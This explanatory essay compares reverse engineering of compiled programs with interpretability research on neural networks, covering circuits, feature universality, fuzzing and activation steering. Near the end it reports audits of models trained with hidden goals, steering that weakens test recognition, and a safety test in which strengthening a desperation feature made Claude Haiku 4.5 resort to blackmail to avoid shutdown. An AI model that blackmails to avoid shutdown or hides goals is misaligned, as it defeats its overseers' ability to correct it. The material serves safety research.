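| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A kept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B kept | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can't tell from the first column which of the three circuits is right: A alone, B alone, or A and B together. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, each of which omits the backup path. Setting each component to 0 in turn shows that only the circuit with both components behaves like the full network. Large models have many such redundant paths, and nobody can test every combination of components.

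Ablation also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pairs of equally sized circuits found by four automated search methods. The paper measured each circuit's faithfulness, then how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often.

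Some disagreement is unsurprising, because faithfulness depends on all the probabilities, while the second measure depends only on the final answer. But when Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the model's original signals, the ranking reversed in 96 of them, so the altered inputs were part of the cause.

Researchers can also overstate a circuit's accuracy by keeping more of the network than they report. A circuit usually consists of selected connections between components, but some tests keep every outgoing connection from each selected component. Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

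### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can check whether these tests work by trying them on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Lindner and colleagues created Tracr in 2023 to compile programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. InterpBench provides partly artificial networks with known mechanisms, and Geng and colleagues used ten of them.

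On one InterpBench task, researchers compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, its agreement with the full model was on average 61 percentage points lower than the better circuit's. When they used resampling instead, the worse circuit scored better in only 1% of comparisons. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher reports how they calculated it.

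#### Decompiling transformers into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, attempt the reverse of Tracr. They first rewrite a transformer as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if simpler arithmetic can replace a rescaling step in each layer. But the program grows exponentially with the number of layers, because it must list every path information can take.

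They then remove parts that hardly affect the output and try to replace learned operations with standard ones, such as "look for the same token". One kind of recovered program finds the most common token by calculating each token's share of the text so far. Others copy sequences or count brackets.

Huang and colleagues accept a recovered program if it matches the original network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. That is a reasonable standard for a new method, but a program could meet it and still disagree with the network on one input in ten. The method often worked on small transformers that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data. It failed on transformers that could not, which suggests that they had not learned a short general program.

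#### A hand-built puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published a network whose weights its staff had designed by hand, and asked people to work out what it did. It output 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* tells how a university student named Alex approached it. The last two layers checked whether 16 numbers matched 16 stored values. For each number v and stored value x, they calculated

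f(v − x − 1) − 2f(v − x) + f(v − x + 1)

where f turns negative numbers into zero. For whole numbers, this equals 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise.

The rest of the network was harder to understand. Alex reduced it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging those that only passed values along, but automatic solvers still could not find an input that worked. He noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and guessed that the network was calculating a hash, a scrambled summary of the input that is hard to reverse. He calculated several common hashes of some text, compared them with the values inside the network, and found that one called MD5 matched.

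This was strong evidence, but Alex knew it did not prove that the network always calculated MD5. The network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, and he traced the error to the part that stored the input's length. When he reported this, Jane Street told him that the bug was unintentional, so even the designers' description of their own network had been slightly wrong. The answer to the puzzle was a pair of English words, which Alex found by trying combinations from a large enough word list.

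Other puzzles, including the monthly ones in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, use trained networks. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes recovering the hidden rule behind an image network's training labels. Knowing the rule makes an answer easier to check, but a network can learn to follow a rule without calculating it the way the rule's author would.

### When several explanations pass

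In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic can do this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0.

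Because the network was small, Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns logical steps to a circuit's neurons. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network whose responses to interventions matched each one. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

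As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions lowered the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not reduce it to one.

Decompilation has a milder version of this problem. Nobody can tell from the binary which of Godbolt's four adding functions the programmer wrote, but what the processor does is not in dispute. Méloux's explanations, by contrast, give conflicting accounts of the network's intermediate calculations.

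It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task, and attributes this to superposition. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

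Makou and colleagues report more reassuring results. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying the token that followed an earlier sequence, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Many of the differences therefore seem to depend on which redundant connections the search method picked, and do not show that the model uses several mechanisms.

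That conclusion may not apply to other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

#### Choosing the shortest explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a way to choose among explanations. It requires an explanation to describe what each part of a network does and how the parts combine to produce the network's behaviour. For a network that computes XOR, a table of the four inputs and their outputs would fail because it describes the behaviour but not the hidden neurons.

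They then apply a principle called minimum description length, which adds two costs:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

An overly simple explanation needs many corrections, while one that lists every weight needs none but is very long. Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation whose error stays within a set limit. Favoring short explanations also deals with the problem that every circuit is technically an exact explanation of itself, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls the trivial interpretation.

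A description's length is hard to measure because it depends partly on what the reader already understands. A description that uses familiar concepts may be easier to follow than a mathematically shorter one. As a practical substitute, Gauderis and colleagues measure how long it takes to describe the parts and their connections, and hope that simpler structures will usually be easier for people to understand. They develop the theory and leave practical tools to later work.

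Méloux and colleagues had already doubted that simplicity could identify the correct explanation. They questioned whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation for using one more neuron, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. A short explanation is easier to use, but training does not necessarily produce the shortest mechanism.

They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. This seems right for someone who wants to turn off one behaviour and can check that the change worked. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what a network will do on untested inputs, because explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree there. Alex's MD5 explanation worked until the input reached 33 characters. Ruling out such failures would take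 a proof that covers every input.

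## Recognising components that have been seen before

Checking an explanation takes so much work that analysts prefer to reuse existing ones. Most programs contain a lot of code from standard libraries, which handle routine jobs such as comparing text and opening files. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* describes an extreme case in which a program that only prints "Hello, world!", built with one well-known compiler, contained 58 library functions and one function by its author. The company found that about half the functions in real programs come from libraries.

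An analyst who works out what a library function does by reading its instructions learns only what the documentation already says. Analysts therefore try to label these functions first and remove them from view. The labels also make the remaining code easier to read. For example, if an unknown function calls `strcmp`, it is comparing two pieces of text.

### Matching library code by its bytes

FLIRT, short for Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology, has done this labelling in IDA since 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*. For each library function, it stores a pattern made from the first 32 bytes. Some of those bytes differ from program to program, mostly because they hold the addresses of other functions, which the compiler does not know in advance. FLIRT masks them. These are the openings of three patterns from an old C library, with dots for the masked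 bytes:

```
55 8B EC 0E FF 76 04 .. .. .. .. .. 59 59 5D C3   _registerbgidriver
55 8B EC 1E B4 1A C5 56 04 CD 21 1F 5D C3         _setdta
55 8B EC 1E B4 2F CD 21 06 53 B4 1A 8B 56 06 CD   _findfirst
```

All three functions begin with `55 8B EC`, a standard opening, so FLIRT stores those bytes once, at the root of a tree. The fourth byte separates the first function from the other two, and the sixth separates `_setdta` from `_findfirst`. A lookup needs only a few comparisons, even in a library with thousands of functions.

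When functions have the same first 32 bytes, FLIRT calculates a checksum from the bytes that follow, stopping at the next masked one. A checksum is a short number that nearly always changes if any byte changes. This separates `_chmod` (checksum 5F33) from `_access` (9A62). It can't separate `_strupr` and `_strlwr`, which convert text to upper and lower case and differ only in which function they call, so FLIRT has to identify the called function before it can tell them apart. Standard libraries, especially C++ ones, often contain identical code under different names, as with `_remove` and `_unlink`, and the person who prepares the signatures has to decide which to keep.

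Hex-Rays considers a wrong label worse than a missing one, so FLIRT ignores very short functions unless they refer to something with a name. Even so, FLIRT does not compare the whole function, because its checksum stops at the first masked byte. Analysts can also turn functions they have named in one binary into signatures for the next.

### Finding code that has been recompiled

Exact signatures stop working when the library is compiled differently. A new compiler version may use different registers, and a higher optimisation level may rearrange the instructions. If the compiler inlines a function, there is no separate function to find. FLIRT has separate signature files for different compilers and recognises the compiler from a program's start-up code, but nobody can prepare a file for every combination of version and settings.

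Similarity search looks for functions that are similar to a known one. Most of the recent tools convert each function into a vector, called an embedding, and search a database for the nearest vectors. A common design, the graph neural network, uses the function's control-flow graph. It starts with a few numbers for each block, such as how often each common instruction appears, and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of connected blocks. It then combines the numbers from all the blocks into one vector. Training moves the vectors for two compilations of the same source code closer together and the vectors for unrelated functions further apart.

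In *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) tested ten approaches on the same data. They measured AUC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen matching pair of functions a higher score than a non-matching pair, so guessing scores 0.5. A simple method that hashes the raw bytes scored 0.99 when only the compiler version differed, but 0.55 when the compiler, optimisation level and processor could all differ. The best graph neural network scored 0.87 on that harder task, but when it had to pick the right function from 101 candidates, its first choice was correct only 44% of the time.

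Newer tools are much better. In *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared nine of them on more than seven million functions. The best was a language model for source code that the team had adapted to decompiled functions. It ranked the right function first in 85% of searches among 10,000 candidates and 78% among 100,000, even though the build settings could differ in any way.

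Inlining explains many of the remaining failures. Two builds of a function can differ substantially if the compiler inlined a helper function in only one of them. When Shi and colleagues varied the optimisation level, this mismatch affected 33% of all the functions they searched for, but over 80% of the functions that the two best tools failed to find.

They also searched 3.7 million functions from the firmware of real devices for copies of 54 functions with known security flaws. A combination of the two best tools found 76% of the copies within the top 25 results. But of 500 confirmed copies that the team checked, only 280 had the flaw. The others came from versions without it, which the tools could not distinguish from the flawed ones.

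All of these tests use copies of the same source code. Fan, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EXHIB*, added a test with functions that different people had written for the same programming-contest problem. These AUC scores show how four tools performed:

| Tool | What it compares | Different compiler version | Any build settings | Independently written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
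| SAFE | Instructions, read like text | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gemini (unrelated to Google's model) | Control-flow graph | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| HermesSim | Graph of how instructions depend on each other | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

HermesSim recognises recompiled code almost perfectly, but it is no better than a hash of the raw bytes at matching two contest entries that solve the same problem. No tool in the study ranked the right function first more than 34% of the time on that second test. This result is the most relevant one for neural networks, because two separately trained networks are more like two contest entries than two copies of the same library.

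### Do networks learn the same parts?

A catalogue of known network parts would be useful only if training keeps producing the same ones. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, a speculative claim that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because each network could have its own procedure for every task. This seems too strong, since researchers could still automate the work and repeat it for each network, although much less of what they learned from one network would apply to the next.

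The first evidence came from parts that researchers recognised in one network after another. Curve detectors are neurons in image networks that respond to curves at a particular angle. Induction heads are attention heads in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Induction heads tend to appear suddenly during training, as the model's error drops sharply. These examples show that some parts recur, but they don't show what share of a network those parts make up.

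Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured that share. They used five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data, which differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and calculated how closely each neuron's activations tracked those of every neuron in the other models. Some correlation would arise by chance, so they also compared each neuron with randomly rotated versions of the other models' layers. The score for a neuron was

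average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation after rotation)

A neuron counted as universal if its score was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1%, compared with about 4% in the small version. Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings. One activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another activates in medical text.

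*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the models' error. But the shares of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are very low for networks that differ only in their seed. The test is also strict because it matches individual neurons, so it would miss a concept that two models represented with different combinations of neurons.

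#### One dictionary for several models

Researchers have recently looked for shared features instead, by training sparse autoencoders on several models at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one list of features for four language models from different developers, with about a billion weights per model. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into strengths for the shared features, and its own decoder, which converts those strengths back into activations. The shared list accounted for 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate lists did.

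For each token, the 128 most active features are selected for each model. When the selection was made separately for each model, all four shared 59 of the 128 on average. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. Any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features, and this was also true of a model that was not used to train the autoencoder.

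Some of this agreement is built in, because Ognev and colleagues trained the encoders to choose the same features and to let each model's features reconstruct the others' activations. They did not train the features to have the same meaning, so their tests of meaning are better evidence. A written description that fitted a feature well in one model usually fitted it well in the others too, with a correlation of 0.93. But the correlation was only 0.37 for a score of whether changing the feature had the effect its description predicted. The models seem to share many concepts but use them differently.

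*What, Where, and How* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about two models trained on computer code. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits developed differently from layer to layer.

The agreement between trained networks probably comes from their training data. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how often the same dimensions appear across 162 trained image networks. Dimensions from untrained networks scored 0.047, barely above the 0.030 for random noise, so architecture alone does not produce the dimensions that trained networks share. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that the structure inside trained networks may mostly reflect structure in the data.

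### Evidence against universality

Researchers can get different features even from the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

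This is a problem with the measuring tool, since the network never changed. It still matters for a catalogue, because an entry that disappears when someone repeats the analysis is a poor reference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that change from seed to seed tend to lie within the same small regions of the activation space, much as two surveyors could map the same field with axes pointing in different directions. A catalogue might therefore need to record some whole regions instead of individual features.

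Another objection is that networks can learn different methods for the same task. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. They reported that networks trained on the same data had learned completely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) later disputed this, showing that under certain conditions all these networks arrange their intermediate values in the same family of geometric shapes.

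Both descriptions could be right, because they compare the networks at different levels of detail. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two networks can match: they can give the same outputs, use the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same jobs. The evidence for universality is strong for the information represented and weak for individual components. Reverse engineers need to know whether networks use the same steps, and the evidence on that is still mixed.

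### What a catalogue of features could save

A library function appears in two programs because someone copied it, so an exact match holds for every input, under the same conditions as in matching decompilation. Two separately trained networks, by contrast, have similar features because they learned from similar data. Researchers match these features by their correlation on the text they tested, so a match may not hold on unusual text.

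Networks do sometimes contain copied parts, because developers often start with an existing open model's weights and train them further. Ognev and colleagues added one such model, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, to their finished dictionary. The shared features described its activations as well as a dictionary made for it alone did. This is closer to recognising a modified library than to recognising a second solution to the same problem, though further training can change how the model uses a familiar feature.

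*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to a signature library, a reference atlas. Wu and Che learn a list of features from four models, interpret it once, and then use it to describe a fifth. They run the original four on the same text as the fifth and estimate how well their features predict its activations, rather than reading the features from the fifth model directly. A second list covers whatever the atlas can't predict.

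This second list could save an auditor a lot of searching. Wu and Che trained hidden goals into two models, and one of the goals was to promote a fictional dessert brand. In all six runs of their ranking test, a feature for the hidden goal came first on the list of what the atlas had missed. FLIRT helps in the same way by labelling the library code, which leaves the analyst with the functions specific to the program.

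A catalogue could also suggest names for features and save researchers from writing the same descriptions for every new model. But many entries would have no reliable name to reuse. In the SharedSAE study, only about 11% of the descriptions clearly fitted a feature in a given model, similar to the results for separate dictionaries.

An auditor also could not safely ignore a feature because it looked familiar, as an analyst ignores `strcmp`. A feature for deception might help one model recognise lies in a novel and help another tell lies, so the auditor would still have to test what it does. Much of a new model can also be unfamiliar. Despite its success with hidden goals, the atlas failed to account for 59% of the variation in the activations of one new model, Mistral, and 73% in another, Qwen.

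## Running the system to learn what it does

When reverse engineers can't tell what code does by reading it, they run it. They can pause the program and inspect its state, run it on huge numbers of inputs, or calculate which input would make it do a particular thing. Interpretability researchers can use versions of all three methods to test what a familiar-looking feature does in a new network.

### Pausing and recording a program

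On x86 processors, a debugger usually sets a breakpoint by overwriting the first byte of the chosen instruction with `CC`, which stops the program and hands control to the debugger. The analyst can then read the registers and memory, change them, and let the program continue, either freely or one instruction at a time.

An analyst could use this to work out what the total-debt function adds up. They would pause it at 401009, just after it loads a number into `edx`. Suppose `edx` holds 200, −50 and 75 on three passes through the loop, and the function returns 50. The function seems to add up the negative numbers and reverse the sign. To test this, the analyst runs it again, changes −50 to −80 during the pause, and checks whether the result becomes 80.

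Tracing records a run without stopping it, and the traces can be enormous. *SAGE*, by Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, describes a Microsoft testing tool and mentions a single run of Excel on 45,000 bytes of input that took nearly a billion instructions. The tool's traces also capture anything unpredictable that happened during the run, so an analyst can replay it exactly.

### From random inputs to guided ones

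*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the accident that led to fuzzing. One of the three was working from home over a phone line during a storm. The rain added stray characters to the commands, and some of these made standard programs crash. The team then wrote `fuzz`, a program that generates random characters, and used it to test 88 utilities on several versions of Unix. On each version they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. They did not check whether the others gave correct output.

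Purely random input rarely gets past a program's first checks, so most of the code never runs. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) improve on it with a simple loop:

1. Take an input from a collection and change it slightly.
2. Run the program and record which edges it follows. An edge is a connection between two blocks in the control-flow graph.
3. If the run followed a new edge, add the input to the collection.
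4. Repeat, and save any input that causes a crash.

The fuzzer therefore builds on inputs that got further than earlier ones. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for open-source projects, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 with almost no false alarms. Someone has to write a fuzz target, a short program that passes the inputs to the code under test, but language models can now do this too. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports 26 vulnerabilities found with targets that AI had written or improved, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google has since added an AI agent that writes fixes.

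### A branch that random inputs almost never reach

Some conditions give a fuzzer nothing to build on. This function, adapted from an example by Godefroid and colleagues, fails for one value of a 32-bit input:

```c
void check(unsigned int x) {
    if (x + 3 == 13)
        fail();
}
```

A 32-bit number has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that at least one of N random inputs triggers the failure is

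P = 1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^N

The chance of guessing correctly within a billion tests is only 21%. A 50% chance takes about three billion tests, or nearly five weeks at 1,000 tests per second. Edge coverage doesn't help, because a wrong guess of 9 follows the same edges as a wrong guess of 4 billion.

Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown and works out what the program does to it:

1. The program adds 3, so the tool stores the expression x + 3.
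2. At the comparison, it splits the run in two. One copy has the constraint x + 3 = 13 and the other has x + 3 ≠ 13.
3. It passes the first constraint to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and conditions. The solver returns x = 10.

The list of constraints along one route through the program is its path condition. KLEE, the tool Cadar, Dunbar and Engler describe in *KLEE*, follows both copies at every such branch. It also adds its own branches before dangerous operations. Before a division, for example, it uses the solver to check whether the divisor could be zero. SAGE instead starts from an ordinary run, say with x = 0, records the constraints along the way, and reverses them one at a time to get new inputs.

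A compiler would probably simplify the condition in `check` to x = 10, so the answer would be visible in the disassembly without a solver. Solvers are more useful when a program spreads a condition over many instructions. In one exercise from Portland State University's *Symbolic Execution with angr*, a program accepts an eight-character serial number, and there are 95^8 (about 6.6 quadrillion) candidates made of printable characters. The student gives angr, an open-source tool for analysing binaries, eight unknown characters and tells it to look for a run that prints "Correct" and abandon any that prints "Wrong". angr returns `ADGJMPSV`.

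How hard a program is to fuzz depends on how it makes its comparisons. Godefroid and colleagues also describe a program that checks its input for the four characters `bad!`. Four random bytes match with the same probability as before, 1 in 2^32. But this program checks each byte separately, so each correct byte reaches a new edge. A fuzzer that works through the bytes in order and keeps each correct one needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tests.

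SAGE has found serious flaws in real software this way. Microsoft had fuzzed the Windows code for animated cursors extensively without finding a critical bug in it. SAGE started with a valid cursor file and no information about the format. It took 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 tests to produce a file that crashed the code.

### Path explosion

The number of paths grows much faster than the program. A program that makes n independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^n paths. The times below assume that a tool could process a million paths per second, which is generous.

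| Independent branches | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 million billion years |

Two inputs, one that takes all the branches and one that takes none, would cover every edge in any of these programs. A fuzzer could therefore reach 100% edge coverage and leave nearly every path untested.

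Loops make the problem worse. *(State of) The Art of War* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a loop that counts how many of 100 characters are the letter Z. The program overflows its memory if the count is between 8 and 16. Each character adds a branch, so symbolic execution has up to 2^100 paths to explore. A fuzzer should find the flaw easily, because many inputs trigger it. The same program also has a branch that runs only for one specific 32-bit number, and the solver does better there.

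They compared the methods on programs from a US government hacking contest, with 24 hours for each.

| Method | Programs with a flaw found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution | 16 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution, with and without merging similar paths | 23 | 0 |
| Fuzzing with AFL | 68 | 0 |
| AFL, with symbolic execution when it gets stuck | 77 | 0 |
| Static analysis of possible values | 27 | 130 |

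Merging paths reduces their number but gives the solver more complicated expressions, so the two versions of symbolic execution found different flaws. Most of these flaws were near the start of the program. The combined method avoids much of the path explosion because the solver examines only paths close to those AFL has already taken. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) recommends the same kind of combination and reports that solving constraints is still the main bottleneck.

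Symbolic execution can do very well on small programs. KLEE's tests covered over 90% of the lines, on average, in 89 standard Unix utilities. But KLEE also tracked as many as 95,982 states at once on `hostid`, a utility that prints a computer's identification number.

### Reading what a network has computed

A network is in many ways easier to run under observation than a program. Its output depends only on its weights and input, plus any random choice of the next token. A program also relies on services from the operating system, and angr has to imitate every one the program requests, of the more than 300 that Linux provides. A researcher with a network's weights can record every activation, stop after any layer, change any number and repeat the run.

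Every input to a neural network passes through nearly the same operations, apart from the choice of experts in some models. A researcher therefore has to interpret the values those operations produce rather than note which parts ran.

| Question | On a program | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| What is this value? | Read a register at a breakpoint | Read activations with a probe or lens |
| Does it affect the result? | Change it and continue | Patch or steer the activations |
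| What led to this result? | Follow a trace | Build an attribution graph |
| Which input triggers this part? | Fuzz, or solve constraints | Search for inputs that excite it |
| How much have the tests reached? | Edge coverage | Neuron coverage |

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples and records the vector x at one layer. A fitting program chooses weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for harmful requests and negative for the rest. Trained classifiers usually beat hand-picked neurons in Shone and Dunlap's comparison. But the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, and a successful probe only shows that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

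A lens can show something the researcher didn't think to look for. The simplest kind, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's output, which gives a score for every token. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers, although the answer is "Austin".

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead estimates how the later layers transform what they receive. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number would change if each earlier number increased slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in sample text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activations into clusters, fitting a separate table to each, and mostly discarding the clusters that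 gave poor results. In their tests, the new version revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

### Changing activations between runs

Activation patching is the closest equivalent to changing a value while a program is paused, except that the new value comes from another run. A researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". The researcher records the activations on both, then reruns the first prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the second.

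Suppose the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If patching one neuron lowers the difference from 3 to 1, that neuron accounts for

(3 − 1) / (3 − (−3)) = 1/3

of the gap. These shares need not add up to 1, because networks can have backup paths.

Each patch requires another run, and a model the size of GPT-3 has 4.7 million neurons at every token. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

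estimated effect = (v₁ − v₂) × slope

Here v₁ and v₂ are a neuron's activations on the two prompts, and the slope is how quickly the score difference changes as the activation changes. The estimate can be badly wrong if the slope isn't constant. Suppose the score difference is zero until the activation reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Going from 0 to 2 raises the score difference by 1, but using the slope at 2 gives an estimate of 2. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope at several points between 0 and 2. Half of the points have a slope of 0 and half have a slope of 1, so the estimate becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1.

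Arora and colleagues tested integrated gradients and a faster method, RelP, on subject–verb agreement. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and checked the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. Integrated gradients needed ten gradient calculations per prompt. RelP needed only one, because it replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear ones fitted to the current input, and it was more accurate in almost every comparison. RelP found the circuit of about 200 neurons that reproduced the model's choice of verb.

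#### Attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, the nodes are the neurons or features active on one prompt, and the edges estimate how much each one raised or lowered the activation of the next. The researcher discards weak connections and works backwards from the model's answer. The nearest equivalent for a program is an execution trace containing only the steps that affected the result.

Arora and colleagues built graphs of how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B contribute to its answers to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and could change the answer by altering those groups. These interventions are important evidence because every edge in a graph is an estimate. Each graph describes only one prompt and can take hours to interpret.

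#### Steering

In steering, the researcher chooses the change instead of copying it from another run. If d is the direction of a feature and x is the current vector, the model continues with

x + αd

where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less able to recognise tests was steering with a negative α.

Steering can show that two similar features have different functions. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that seemed to mean "green". Weakening the first changed the answer to "red", while weakening the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colours as computer codes. When they asked for the code for green, weakening the second feature changed the answer from `00FF00` to `0000FF`, which is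 blue.

They found the same pattern in a safety test that gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to avoid shutdown through blackmail. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. An auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have tested one of the others and concluded that desperation had no effect.

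### Searching for inputs that excite a component

Researchers often get these labels by looking for inputs that strongly activate a component. The easy way is to run the network on a large collection of text and keep the passages with the highest activations. Researchers can also construct an input. For an image network, a program can start with random pixels, calculate how each pixel affects the chosen neuron, adjust them all slightly to increase the activation, and repeat. Constructing text this way is harder because a program can't adjust a word by a small amount.

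Gradients give this search an advantage over fuzzing. In `check`, a wrong guess gives no information about the right answer, but a neuron that responds weakly to an image usually responds a little more after each adjustment to the image. The advantage disappears if the network computes something like the MD5 hash in Jane Street's puzzle. The solvers used in symbolic execution also fail on strong hashes, according to the Portland State course.

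Goel and colleagues measured how much the passages that most activate a feature reveal about what it does. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, weakening only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

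With only the most activating passages, Claude scored 0.457 (lower is better), barely better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes gave 0.446. Information about which later features each one influences helped more, and all three together gave 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers deliberately chose similar features. Still, the result suggests that labels based on activating text are a poor guide when several candidates look alike. A reverse engineer would have a similar problem trying to learn what a function does from a list of the inputs that cause the program to call it.

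### Neuron coverage

Line and edge coverage are nearly useless for testing a network, because one image runs almost all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute:

coverage = neurons with an activation above t on at least one test input / all neurons

The tester chooses the threshold t. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so they left about 42% of the neurons in one network uncovered.

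*DeepXplore* used the measure to guide a search. It ran several networks on the same input and used gradients to look for changes to the input that made the networks disagree and activated neurons that earlier tests had not reached. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to networks. Other researchers made the measure finer. One version divides each neuron's usual range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), checks whether a sign change in one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

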